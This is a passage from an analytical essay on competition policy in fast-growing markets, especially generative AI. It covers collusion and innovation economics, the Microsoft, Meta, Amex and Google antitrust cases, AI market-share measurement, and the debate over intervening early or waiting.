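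Growth makes a difference only in borderline cases. If firms can see and answer a price cut within a month, and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, d is about 0.99 and even 100 firms pass the test. Passing the test means only that collusion is possible, since nobody expects 100 firms to collude tacitly. Collusion is harder when firms can't see one another's prices, have different costs or often release better products. All of these apply to AI developers, which negotiate large contracts in private and release new models every few months.

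Fast memory chips are a more likely case, because entry is very expensive. With only three main producers, the required value is 0.67, so a d of 0.7 is enough even without growth. Several memory makers pleaded guilty to fixing prices between 1999 and 2002, though they used explicit agreements. Collusion is harder for them partly because demand for memory rises and falls sharply. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that firms are most tempted to undercut at the top of a boom, when they have a lot to gain now and less to lose later.

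### Larger prizes for innovation

Market power can also harm buyers by slowing innovation, although economists have long disagreed about whether it does. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) contrasts two classic positions. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because it already profits from the old product. Joseph Schumpeter had argued in 1942 that large firms drove much of economic progress, and that the hope of temporary market power encourages innovation.

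The second market illustrates Arrow's argument. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a unit from $4 to $2. The monopolist's profit rises from $90 to $160, so the invention is worth $70 to it. If the market is instead competitive and sells 60 units, an inventor can license the method for $2 a unit and earn $120. If the research costs $100, only the inventor in the competitive market will pay for it.

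In the first market, the invention is worth $120 in both cases, because the monopolist already sells to all 60 buyers. Arrow's disadvantage for monopoly disappears there, as the deadweight loss did.

If the number of buyers in the second market doubles, the invention is worth $140 to the monopolist and $240 to the outside inventor, so both would now spend $100 on the research. Growth can therefore lead a monopolist to make an improvement it would have neglected in a fixed market, but the monopolist still has less reason to innovate than the inventor in a competitive market.

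Arrow's comparison assumes that the monopolist is safe from entry. A monopolist that fears losing its market may pay more for an invention than an entrant would, as in the patent example earlier. The comparison can also change for new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* models a new product that is a partial substitute for the old one. A monopolist can sell both without the two competing on price, while a newcomer would have to compete with the seller of the old one. In that model, the monopolist has more reason to innovate than the newcomer if the new product is better than the old one.

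Shapiro thinks Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible. Firms innovate when a better product would win them profitable sales, and when they can keep enough of the gain before others copy it. Switching costs reduce the sales a better product can win, and growth increases them by adding uncommitted buyers. Growth does less to help firms keep the gain, since a large market also attracts imitators, and AI developers already have followers only a few months behind.

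Competition can matter even before a market has any sales. In January 2004 the FTC decided not to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme replacement treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The FTC's chairman pointed to the lack of a general causal relationship between competition and innovation. Shapiro replies that authorities know enough to presume harm when the only two firms pursuing a line of research merge, unless the firms can show that the merger would help them innovate.

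In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues looked for a general relationship between the two in data on 311 companies listed in London, across 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition and then fell, in an inverted U. It peaked where margins were about 5 per cent of sales after the cost of capital, close to the margin of the typical industry in the sample. The pattern remained when they used privatisations, the European single market and decisions by the British competition authority to isolate the effect of competition.

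Their explanation is that more competition makes firms at the same technical level innovate harder to escape competing with each other. It discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because that firm expects to earn little by catching up with a fierce rival. A larger prize encourages both kinds of firm. In their model, if a follower cannot copy the leader for free, quadrupling the leader's profit relative to research costs doubles the rate of innovation by evenly matched firms and by followers.

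The leading AI developers are closely matched, which suggests that competition between them encourages research. But the study covers established companies and provides little evidence about startups, and it does not test whether the pattern changes when a market grows.

*Antitrust in Innovative Industries* (Segal and Whinston, 2007) considers what happens when a successful entrant becomes the next incumbent. A rule that protects entrants raises a startup's profits when it enters but lowers them later, when a newer startup challenges it, and investors consider both effects. Suppose a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and the incumbent has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced each year. Each dollar the startup will lose under the rule when it is replaced is then worth about 64 cents at the time it enters. If the rule gives entrants $10 million and takes the same amount from the incumbents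 they replace, the startup gains about $3.6 million overall, and innovation rises.

Now suppose the market will double next year and then stay at that size. The startup enters while the market is small, so protection is worth only $5 million to it now. It still expects to lose the equivalent of $6.4 million later, so the rule makes innovation less attractive. The faster a market grows, the less likely protecting entrants is to encourage innovation today. This calculation assumes that investors will wait, so it may understate how much startups that can barely raise money need early profits.

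The conflict often disappears when the rule stops an incumbent from deterring research by others. For example, an incumbent may give up some profit to sign long exclusive contracts because they leave a future entrant with fewer customers. For a given rate of innovation, limiting such contracts slightly raises the profits of both the entrant and the incumbent, so startups have more reason to innovate. But the first firm in a new market has no incumbent to be protected from, so a rule that favours later entrants only reduces its expected profits. Segal and Whinston conclude that policies protecting entrants at incumbents' expense slow the creation of new markets.

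## How antitrust law treats market growth

Judges usually consider market growth as evidence and rarely have to decide whether it makes monopoly more or less harmful in general. A company may argue that its market share is out of date, that rising sales prove it did no harm, or that a new technology has made a strong remedy unnecessary. American courts have accepted each of these arguments at least once.

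### Market shares as a forecast

The argument about market shares usually starts with the Supreme Court case *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974). Two coal producers had come under common control in 1959. Together they mined about 23 per cent of the coal in Illinois, where the number of coal companies fell from 144 to 39 between 1957 and 1967. The Court agreed that such figures might normally be enough to find a merger unlawful.

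However, most of the coal now went to power companies, which bought it under long contracts. A producer's sales in any year therefore mainly reflected old contracts, and its chance of winning new ones depended on how much uncommitted coal it had left. United Electric, one of the two companies, had about 52 million tons left to mine, but it had already promised all but 4 million tons to customers and had no prospect of acquiring more. The Court allowed the merger by five votes to four because United Electric's past sales overstated its ability to compete in the future.

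The dissenting judges objected that this evidence described United Electric at the time of the trial, years after the merger. The majority accepted that some later evidence deserves little weight, since a company can behave well while a lawsuit is pending. It still relied on the evidence of United Electric's coal shortage because a company could not fake one.

The same reasoning applies to growing markets, where a leader that wins little of the new demand soon loses share. It can also strengthen the case against a firm with a small share. An AI developer with 5 per cent of this year's sales and a fifth of next year's accelerators is probably a stronger competitor than its share suggests, while a larger rival with no chips on order may be weaker than its share suggests, as United Electric was.

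Almost any technology company can say its market is about to change. *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), a client note from the law firm Skadden, advises companies in fast-changing markets to prepare evidence that past market shares do not predict competition. Courts should give more weight to verifiable facts, such as signed contracts, available capacity and customers who have already switched, than to a company's own forecasts.

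### Rivals with no market share

A firm can be an important rival before it has any market share. In the late 1990s, Windows ran more than 95 per cent of personal computers with Intel-compatible chips. Developers wrote mainly for Windows because it had the most users, and users stayed because it had the most software. Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java technology might have broken this loop, because developers could write programs that ran on top of them and would work on any operating system.

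In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Microsoft had broken the law by obstructing Netscape's browser and Java, even though it agreed that neither belonged in the same market as Windows because neither could yet replace it. Otherwise, the judges wrote, monopolists would have "free reign to squash nascent, albeit unproven, competitors at will", which worried them most in industries where technology changes fast. The government had to show that the two products were reasonable threats when Microsoft acted and that obstructing such threats could contribute significantly to keeping a monopoly, but not that either product would have ended the Windows monopoly.

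This standard could lead a court to condemn a company for obstructing a rival that would have failed anyway. The judges answered that a company should bear the uncertainty its own conduct creates. They thought nobody could "confidently reconstruct" how a product would have developed without the exclusion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) relies on this passage in the Google search case.

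The judges were more cautious about the remedy. They overturned an order to break up Microsoft and told the trial court to consider how closely the company's conduct was connected to its market position. They also said that six years seemed like an eternity in the computer industry. Fast change therefore made a breakup harder to justify, even though it had helped the government prove that Microsoft broke the law.

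### Facebook's market after TikTok

The market changed during the *FTC v. Meta* lawsuit. The FTC sued in December 2020, arguing that Meta had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It defined the market as "personal social networking", in which Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

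In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) found that Americans spend only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They now spend most of the rest watching short videos by strangers, which an AI system picks for each user. Boasberg traced this change partly to smartphones, which 35 per cent of Americans owned in 2011 and 91 per cent in 2024, and to faster and cheaper mobile data. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and by early 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it each month. Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube in the market and found that Meta's share was too low for a monopoly.

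Judge Boasberg relied heavily on evidence of where people went when they stopped using an app. In one experiment, researchers paid people to spend less time on Meta's apps. Other evidence came from outages at Meta and YouTube, India's ban on TikTok, and TikTok's brief shutdown in the United States. Kellogg Hansen (2025), the law firm that represented Meta, reports that he found large and lasting shifts of time between Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

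The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, objects that he gave Meta's experiments decisive weight. One reason for caution is that people's time is nearly fixed, so when they spend less of it on Instagram, they spend more on something else. Suppose people spend 10 of every 100 phone hours on Instagram and 27 on YouTube. If they stop using Instagram and spread those 10 hours in proportion to their other phone use, YouTube gets 27/90, or 30 per cent, of them, even if nobody sees it as a way to keep up with friends. YouTube's gain is strong evidence of close competition only if it is clearly more than 30 per cent of the lost hours.

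Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses revenue wherever a user's hour goes, even if the user spends it sleeping. The lost revenue therefore doesn't show that another activity competes with Meta. Market power depends on whether Meta could show more ads, or let its apps get worse, without losing too many hours to all the alternatives together. An outage removes the app completely, so it doesn't measure how users respond to a small decline in quality.

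The FTC also raised what economists call the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about DuPont's cellophane. A monopolist raises its price until customers begin to leave, so a court that sees customers would switch to other products at that price may wrongly conclude that the company has no monopoly. Facebook is free, so the equivalent of a high price would be too many ads or too little spending on features for friends. Boasberg rejected the argument. He had separately examined the evidence that Meta's quality had suffered and found it unconvincing.

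The appeal is partly about the date at which Meta's market position should be judged. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, the court ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, whether or not it had one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, reports the FTC's reply that the judge should have assessed Meta's position as of the date the agency sued, more than four years before the trial. A large share of a growing market can shrink a great deal in that time, so a rule based only on the present rewards a defendant for delay. But a forced sale of Instagram would do little for competition if TikTok had already restored it.

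Outside groups have filed briefs on both sides. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* supports the FTC, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supports Meta. The Foundation filed its brief on 27 August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit had not scheduled oral argument by that date.

### Rising output as a defence

Economists often describe the harm from market power as a fall in output, because a monopolist raises its price by selling less. Companies therefore point to rising output as evidence that they have done no harm. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018).

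American Express charged shops higher fees than its rivals did, and raised them twenty times between 2005 and 2010. Its contracts forbade shops to steer customers towards cheaper cards, and the government argued that these rules protected American Express from price competition. But the Court, again by five votes to four, treated shops and cardholders as two sides of a single market for transactions. Higher fees for shops were not enough to prove harm, because American Express might have spent the money on rewards that attracted cardholders. The government had to show that the price of the whole transaction was too high, or that there were fewer transactions than competition would have produced. The majority noted that card transactions had grown 30 per cent between 2008 and 2013.

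Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent that we cannot tell from this growth whether transactions would have grown even more without the rules. In the example below, the first line uses the actual growth rate and the second is invented.

| | Transactions in 2008 | Transactions in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| With the rules | 100 | 130 |
| Without the rules | 100 | 150 |

Here the rules reduce transactions in 2013 by 13 per cent, but growth hides this loss of output from anyone who looks only at the first line, just as it hides business stealing. If transactions would otherwise have stayed at 100, the same proportional harm would have cut them to 87, and everyone would have noticed.

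Defenders of the decision can reply that nobody observes how much output would otherwise have grown. If a plaintiff could win by asserting that output should have grown faster, every successful company would be at risk. The government has the burden of proof, and a growing market is at least some evidence against the simplest theory of harm, in which a cartel restricts supply.

This is a good reason to demand evidence of how the market would have grown under different rules, but not to treat its actual growth as that evidence. Investigators can sometimes compare countries, or the years before and after a rule changed. For example, card companies in Australia dropped their bans on surcharges in 2003, and the fees that shops paid then fell. The comparison is imperfect because the central bank also capped some card fees that year.

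Output also fails to reveal harm when demand hardly responds to price, because a monopolist can overcharge buyers without selling much less. An authority that judges by consumer welfare would need to look at prices and quality too.

Google offered a similar defence in the search case. By the U.S. Department of Justice's account, the court found that Google had not shown it needed exclusive contracts to increase the number of searches. The court also found that Google could raise the price of text ads, often by 5 to 15 per cent at a time. A company with rising sales can therefore still lose an antitrust case if there is good evidence on prices. This matters for AI because sales have grown so fast that almost any firm could use rising output as a defence.

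### Generative AI and the remedy for Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Google's share of American searches had grown from 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent in 2020. By 2021 it was paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year under contracts that made it the default search engine and generally shut out its rivals. These contracts covered about half of all American searches and deprived rivals of the user data they needed to improve.

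No witness at the 2023 trial testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Mehta wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He found that the field was highly competitive, with many new entrants and plenty of capital, and that no company kept a clear technical lead for long.

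Mehta was less sure what this meant for search. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But people rarely used chatbots to shop or to find a particular website, and nearly 12 per cent of Google searches are for a particular website. Google's AI summaries had also raised its American searches by 1.5 to 2 per cent. Mehta concluded that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, although the industry expected chatbots to become more like search engines.

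His decision, which applies for six years, gave the government part of what it wanted:

| Area | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution contracts | No exclusive deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and no payments that depend on keeping them in place for over a year | A ban on paying for default positions |
| Data | Some search-index and user data for qualified competitors | Advertising data |
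| Services for competitors | Search results and text ads for five years, largely on ordinary commercial terms | A duty to show users a choice of search engines |
| Ownership | No change | A sale of Chrome, or a possible later sale of Android |

Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) credits AI with sparing Google the harshest outcomes. Mehta gave more traditional reasons for leaving Chrome with Google. He held that the government had overreached, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. He also followed the rule from the Microsoft litigation that a more drastic remedy requires a closer connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly.

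AI more clearly influenced Mehta's decision about Google's payments. He accepted that phone makers and browser developers would tend to stay with Google because it could pay them more. But a ban on the payments could badly hurt companies that depended on the money, and he thought continued payments were easier to accept now that well-funded AI companies might bid against Google. He said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

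The arrival of AI also broadened the remedy. Mehta included Gemini in the ban on exclusive contracts to stop Google from repeating its strategy with chatbots. AI companies that plan to compete in search can qualify for Google's data and search results. Growth in a neighbouring market thus gave him a reason both to be more lenient about Google's payments and to cover products that had played almost no part in the original trial.

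### The appeals over Google's remedy

Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025, and both sides have appealed. Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, Mulholland (2026), argues in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people choose Google because they want it, and that the ruling ignored fast innovation and intense competition. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google wants the D.C. Circuit to reverse the whole decision, or at least cancel its duties to share data and supply search results.

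Google also argues that a remedy for a search monopoly should not cover generative AI, which was not one of the markets it had monopolised. The U.S. Department of Justice replies that Google itself proposed including its AI products in the ban on exclusive contracts. It adds that in the Microsoft litigation the D.C. Circuit similarly allowed the remedy to cover network and server technologies that might later have threatened Windows.

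In its own appeal, which concerns payments, the government relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, a judge must first identify remedies that would restore competition, and may consider harm to other businesses only when choosing among them. The government argues that Mehta never decided whether his order would work without a payment ban. It also warns that the opportunity AI has created may disappear if Google can spend its monopoly profits to keep chatbots out of the best positions.

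The strongest objection to relying on growth instead of a firmer remedy is that new demand helps entrants only if they can reach it, and the incumbent can use profits from the old market to pay for distribution in the new one. Mehta's one-year limit makes each payment less effective, but it does not stop Google from outbidding everyone again the following year.

Events since the decision have given both sides some support. American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* reports that Gemini's share of consumer chatbot use rose from 7 per cent in December 2024 to nearly 30 per cent, and that Apple has chosen Gemini to power Siri. The group campaigns against monopoly, but its figures are consistent with Google's own count of Gemini's users. Google's search revenue is still growing, and so far AI has extended the company's reach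 without ending its lead in search.

ChatGPT, however, built a similar audience without Google's network of default contracts. Google had no rival that large and well funded when it signed most of those contracts. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI will bid for default positions in search, or whether phone makers would accept.

Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in October 2026 Google complained to Mehta's court that the enforcers were demanding measures beyond his order. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December.

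### Measuring shares of AI markets

A court has to measure an AI market before it can tell how the market is changing, and the evidence before Judge Mehta shows how hard measurement is. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85 per cent of the American market in December 2024, with Gemini at 7 per cent and Claude at 3. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI more than 200 million, Gemini 140 million and three other chatbots 155 million between them. That gives ChatGPT about 71 per cent of the total. The concentration index would be about 7,300 by OpenAI's figures and 5,250 by Google's. OpenAI's list has no separate figure for Meta AI, and Google's leaves out Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

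Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four possible measures: turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic. He finds it difficult to get data that cover the whole market and that one can compare across models, because companies and individuals use AI in so many different ways. Each measure leaves something out:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
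|---|---|---|
| Turnover | What customers pay | Free use, and open models that companies run themselves |
| Tokens | The amount of text that models process | How valuable the work is, and any use on private computers |
| Downloads | Interest in open models | Closed models, and what people do after downloading |
| Web traffic | Visits to chatbot websites | Use through an API, a phone app or other software |

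Measuring market share by revenue instead of tokens can change which firm appears to lead. Suppose developer A sells 10 trillion tokens at $10 per million, and developer B sells 40 trillion at $1 per million. Developer C gives its model away, and cloud companies sell 50 trillion tokens of it at 20 cents per million. Developer A has 67 per cent of the revenue but 10 per cent of the tokens. Developer C's model has half the tokens and 7 per cent of the revenue, but none of that revenue goes to C. If companies also run C's model on their own machines, that use doesn't appear in either measure.

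Whether the market appears to be growing can also depend on the measure used. When prices fall quickly, the number of tokens sold may rise sharply while revenue stays level. A defendant could then cite tokens to argue that output is rising, while its opponent cites revenue to argue that the market is fixed.

Thomas argues that where an authority can't measure market shares properly, it would examine competition directly in a single step, instead of defining a market, calculating shares and then assessing market power. For example, it might survey companies about what they would do if their AI supplier raised its price by 10 per cent. He thinks more research of this kind is needed.

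This approach is sensible, since a precise share of the wrong quantity can be worse than no share at all. But it makes the authorities' work harder. American agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, and the companies must then try to prove otherwise. Without reliable shares, the agencies can't rely on this presumption and must prove the effects of each merger from the start, which takes time while the market keeps changing.

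Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, suggests a dashboard of six indices instead of a single number. They cover market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Frontier AI would probably score well on mobility, because the lead often changes, and badly on access to inputs, because chips and memory are scarce. A market share figure would not show either of these facts.

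The hard part is combining these measures. Aoki, who works at the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes weights that differ between technologies and over time. Suppose a market scores 8 out of 10 for mobility and 2 for access to inputs. With equal weights, its combined score is 5. If mobility gets three quarters of the weight, the score is 6.5, and if access to inputs gets three quarters, it is 3.5. Changing the weights over time is reasonable, because chip shortages matter less once new factories open. But an authority should choose the weights before it knows which companies they will favour, so that the dashboard doesn't just reflect the authority's existing opinion.

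### Europe's new merger guidelines

The European Commission tried to address several of these problems in its revised merger guidelines. It published a draft on 30 April 2026 and has since adopted the final text. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) describes the draft as a significant change of approach that gives more recognition to the benefits of scale, innovation and global competitiveness.

In the draft, the Commission gives less weight to past market shares where they are a poor guide to future competition, as in some fast-growing markets. This is close to the reasoning in *General Dynamics*. It can help the merging companies if a large firm shows that its share is about to shrink, or hurt them if the Commission shows that a small firm is about to become important.

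The draft's term for that second possibility is "dynamic competitive potential", which roughly means a firm's ability to become, through innovation, a stronger competitor than its current sales suggest. The term appears in the rules for the innovation shield, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Deals that the shield covers should not, in principle, lead to a finding of harm.

The Commission also treats entrenchment as a harm. A dominant company can entrench its position by buying something that makes its market harder to enter, even if its share barely changes. Suppose a firm with 80 per cent of a market buys a startup with 0.5 per cent. The concentration index rises by 2 × 80 × 0.5, or 80 points, which is too little to trigger the American presumption. But if the startup's sales were tripling each year in a market growing by 50 per cent, its share would double every year and reach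 16 per cent in five years. In *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines*, Cleary Gottlieb expects the Commission to challenge deals that entrench dominance or harm future competition more readily than before.

These rules can conflict, because a startup's small size may bring a deal under the innovation shield while the buyer's dominance is a reason to challenge it. Financier Worldwide's *New era for merger control* reports that businesses, investors and lawyers broadly welcomed the attention to innovation, but that some feared reviews would become less predictable. Those fears are most justified when a large platform wants to buy a promising AI company with few sales, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on how fast the Commission thinks the company would have grown on its own.

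## Intervening early or waiting

A competition authority overseeing a fast-growing market can make two serious mistakes. It can restrict firms when the market would have stayed open anyway, or it can wait until the market has tipped and then be unable to restore competition.

Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who soon became a federal judge, compared these mistakes in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). He thought the first was usually worse. A monopolist's high prices attract rivals, who eventually bring them down, but a court's mistaken ban on a useful practice becomes a precedent, and firms in other industries have to give it up too. He wanted courts to leave firms alone in doubtful cases. Economists call this way of comparing mistakes error-cost reasoning.

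### Comparing the two mistakes

Suppose a market will tip with probability p unless the authority acts. Tipping would cost L, and acting in a market that would have stayed open would cost C. If action always prevents tipping, acting is better when:

pL > (1 − p)C

Suppose the chance of tipping is 20 per cent, L is $100 million and C is $20 million. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100, or $20 million, and acting has an expected cost of 0.8 × 20, or $16 million. The authority should therefore act, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that its action is unnecessary. Acting has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of tipping is above C/(L + C), which is about 17 per cent in this example.

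Growth can raise L, because more buyers will later pay the monopolist's price. It can also raise C, because a mistaken rule may delay products that many more people would have bought. Growth may also change p, because fast growth can make tipping either less or more likely.

| Effect of growth | p | L | C | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
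| No growth | 0.2 | $100m | $20m | $20m | $16m | Act |
| Doubles both costs | 0.2 | $200m | $40m | $40m | $32m | Act |
| Doubles L, quadruples C | 0.2 | $200m | $80m | $40m | $64m | Wait |
| Doubles both, entry halves p | 0.1 | $200m | $40m | $20m | $36m | Wait |
| Doubles both, network effects double p | 0.4 | $200m | $40m | $80m | $24m | Act |

If growth raises both costs in proportion, the right decision stays the same, but getting it right matters more. Fast market growth is therefore a reason to act or to wait only if someone can show which of the three numbers it changes.

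The comparison also depends on how well the action works. If it would prevent only half the loss from tipping, its expected benefit in the first row falls to $10 million, less than its expected cost of $16 million. In these terms, Easterbrook's view is that L is small, because monopolies are temporary, and C is large, because mistaken rules last. The claim that monopolies are temporary is least convincing in a market with strong network effects, where high prices may not be enough to attract a rival.

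### Learning and changing course

An authority can also wait before deciding. Suppose it will know after a year whether the market is going to tip, and acting then would still prevent half the loss. Or it could act now with a rule it can withdraw after a year, which reduces the cost of a mistake from $20 million to $5 million.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | $20 million |
| Act now with a permanent rule | $16 million |
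| Wait a year, then act if necessary | $10 million |
| Act now with a rule that is easy to withdraw | $4 million |

Waiting a year is better than a permanent rule as long as the authority could still prevent more than a fifth of the loss. That is less likely in a market where most users choose a supplier within months. A temporary rule that is easy to withdraw is better than waiting only if it prevents enough of the loss. If it prevented just 60 per cent, its expected cost would rise to $12 million, and waiting would be slightly better.

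### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American policy centre, warned the Department of Justice in 2024 that authorities could end up protecting the market leader in AI if they threatened action whenever a large platform launched an AI product or invested in a startup. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) wrote that ChatGPT had an estimated 60 per cent of visits to AI tools, although Google and Meta had far more data. They thought the large platforms might be ChatGPT's most serious competitors, so deterring them might cause the harm the authorities wanted to prevent.

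The prediction has held up fairly well. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* reports that ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86 per cent in the year to March 2025 to roughly 65 per cent in January 2026, as Gemini grew. Judge Mehta reasoned similarly when he refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome, because Google's competitors promote their own AI products in the same way. But Google could pay for Gemini's growth with profits from its search monopoly, so that growth is also an example of what the other side fears.

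ICLE also points out that Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp and still had less than 1 per cent of the market in January 2026. This figure seems to come from data on visits to chatbot websites, which would miss people who use the assistant inside WhatsApp. Meta AI had about 12 per cent of daily queries in March 2025, by Google's estimate.

ICLE describes acting too late and acting too early as "symmetrical risks", but that symmetry alone is no reason to wait. Its case for waiting depends on its view that tipping is unlikely, because network effects are weak, new firms keep raising money, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have succeeded against much larger incumbents.

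*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this view, using card payments by 174 million American consumers. Only 20 to 45 per cent of a major AI provider's paying customers are still with it a year later, and more people switch around the time of big model releases. Some of those who leave may have stopped paying for AI altogether, but few paying customers seem locked in. Egan and colleagues expect competition to limit prices unless the models come to differ much more in quality. However, only about 2.9 per cent of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, and the study does not cover companies that have built AI into their work.

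RBB Economics argued for vigilance rather than early regulation in its November 2026 study for CCIA. As part of that case, it reported that 28 firms had launched more than 90 models in 2025. *Why current GenAI market dynamics suggest competition is working* (Curry and Haraj Touzani, 2025), an earlier RBB paper also supported by CCIA, recommended enforcement only on clear evidence of harm. It recommended that governments instead lower barriers to entry, for example by making it easier to raise capital and simplifying regulation.

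Those measures would be useful whether or not the market was going to tip. The evidence standard is harder to defend, because many customers may already be locked in by the time prices rise.

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compares early enforcement to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI are mostly a sensible division of labour, with the startup supplying research and the platform supplying money and computers. Corporate investors provided 23 per cent of American venture funding in 2024 and an even larger share for AI startups. If antitrust investigations frightened these investors away, fewer startups could enter. This is an example of C, which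 would be larger in a market where entrants need a lot of computing.

Barnett also gives several reasons to doubt that AI will tip towards one firm. Several large companies have their own models, some developers give theirs away, and different industries can use different ones. He adds that dominant technology companies have often fallen quickly. Nokia's Symbian system had 37 per cent of the mobile operating system market in early 2009 and 4 per cent five years later, after Google had released Android. But Android and Apple's iOS then took nearly all of the market and still have it, so the fall of one leader does not guarantee lasting competition.

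Goldstein and Salib go furthest, suggesting that even if AI did turn out to be a natural monopoly, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". About four firms compete at the frontier, and each can profit from an advance only until followers catch up, so it has a reason to keep innovating. They believe this level of concentration may be close to the best for innovation.

They limit their argument to general-purpose models and accept that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. An authority could agree with everything they say about models and still investigate a chipmaker.

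### The case for acting early

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue instead for intervening early in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Goldstein and Salib's summary, Narechania and Sitaraman argue that delay ignores harm AI companies are already causing, and that a monopolist would later have more power to oppose regulation. They suggest that the government consider regulating prices and products, funding competitors, building a public AI service, or giving the public a say in how AI companies are run.

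Their political argument is a reason to doubt the calculation that favours waiting a year. An authority may learn that a market is tipping and still be unable to act, because the leading company has become rich enough to fight every proposal. Growth makes this more likely, since it gives the company more money, more users and more businesses that depend on it.

Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu make a narrower proposal in *Nascent Competitors* (2020). They define a nascent competitor as a firm whose future innovation seriously threatens an incumbent, and argue that authorities should protect such firms even when nobody knows whether they will succeed. Suppose a startup has a one in ten chance of becoming a rival worth $10 billion to customers. If an incumbent buys the startup to shut it down, customers lose $1 billion in expected value, even though the startup would probably have failed.

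Hemphill and Wu answer the worry about investment by limiting their rule to purchases by the incumbents that a startup threatens most. Investors could still sell to anyone else. They would give particular weight to internal documents showing a plan to suppress a rival, and would let authorities re-examine a deal if such evidence appears later. Their approach keeps C low, a large advantage over regulating the whole industry. It works less well if the threatened incumbent is the only company rich enough to buy the startup, as it might be in a bust of the kind Wheeler describes.

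The Open Markets Institute wants authorities to act before the large platforms control new AI markets. The November issue of its *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) introduces reports on the platforms' power over AI agents and driverless taxis. It also calls a proposal for the government to take shares in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". One obvious difficulty is that a government with shares in a monopolist would lose money by making it compete.

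Many competition officials think they acted too late on the previous generation of technology companies. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in early 2024 that "we don't want to repeat the mis-steps of the past with AI". Jonathan Kanter, then head of antitrust at the Department of Justice, warned that feedback effects could let dominant firms control new markets. Manne and colleagues quote both critically. Andreas Mundt, head of Germany's competition authority, called AI a "first-class fire accelerator" for anticompetitive behaviour.

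This experience is relevant, but it may also bias officials. They more easily remember the markets that tipped while they waited than those where waiting turned out to be right. Manne and colleagues argue that the same officials should ask why their theories about data did not predict OpenAI's success.

The better arguments for acting early concern particular layers and the links between them. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) report that many of the concerns they raised in 2024 have proved justified, and consider computing the most significant bottleneck. The economics consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) explains that concentration in one digital service can spread to neighbouring ones, where large scale may bring buyers no benefit. Early action could stop this spread, but the important links between markets are often easier to see after it has happened.

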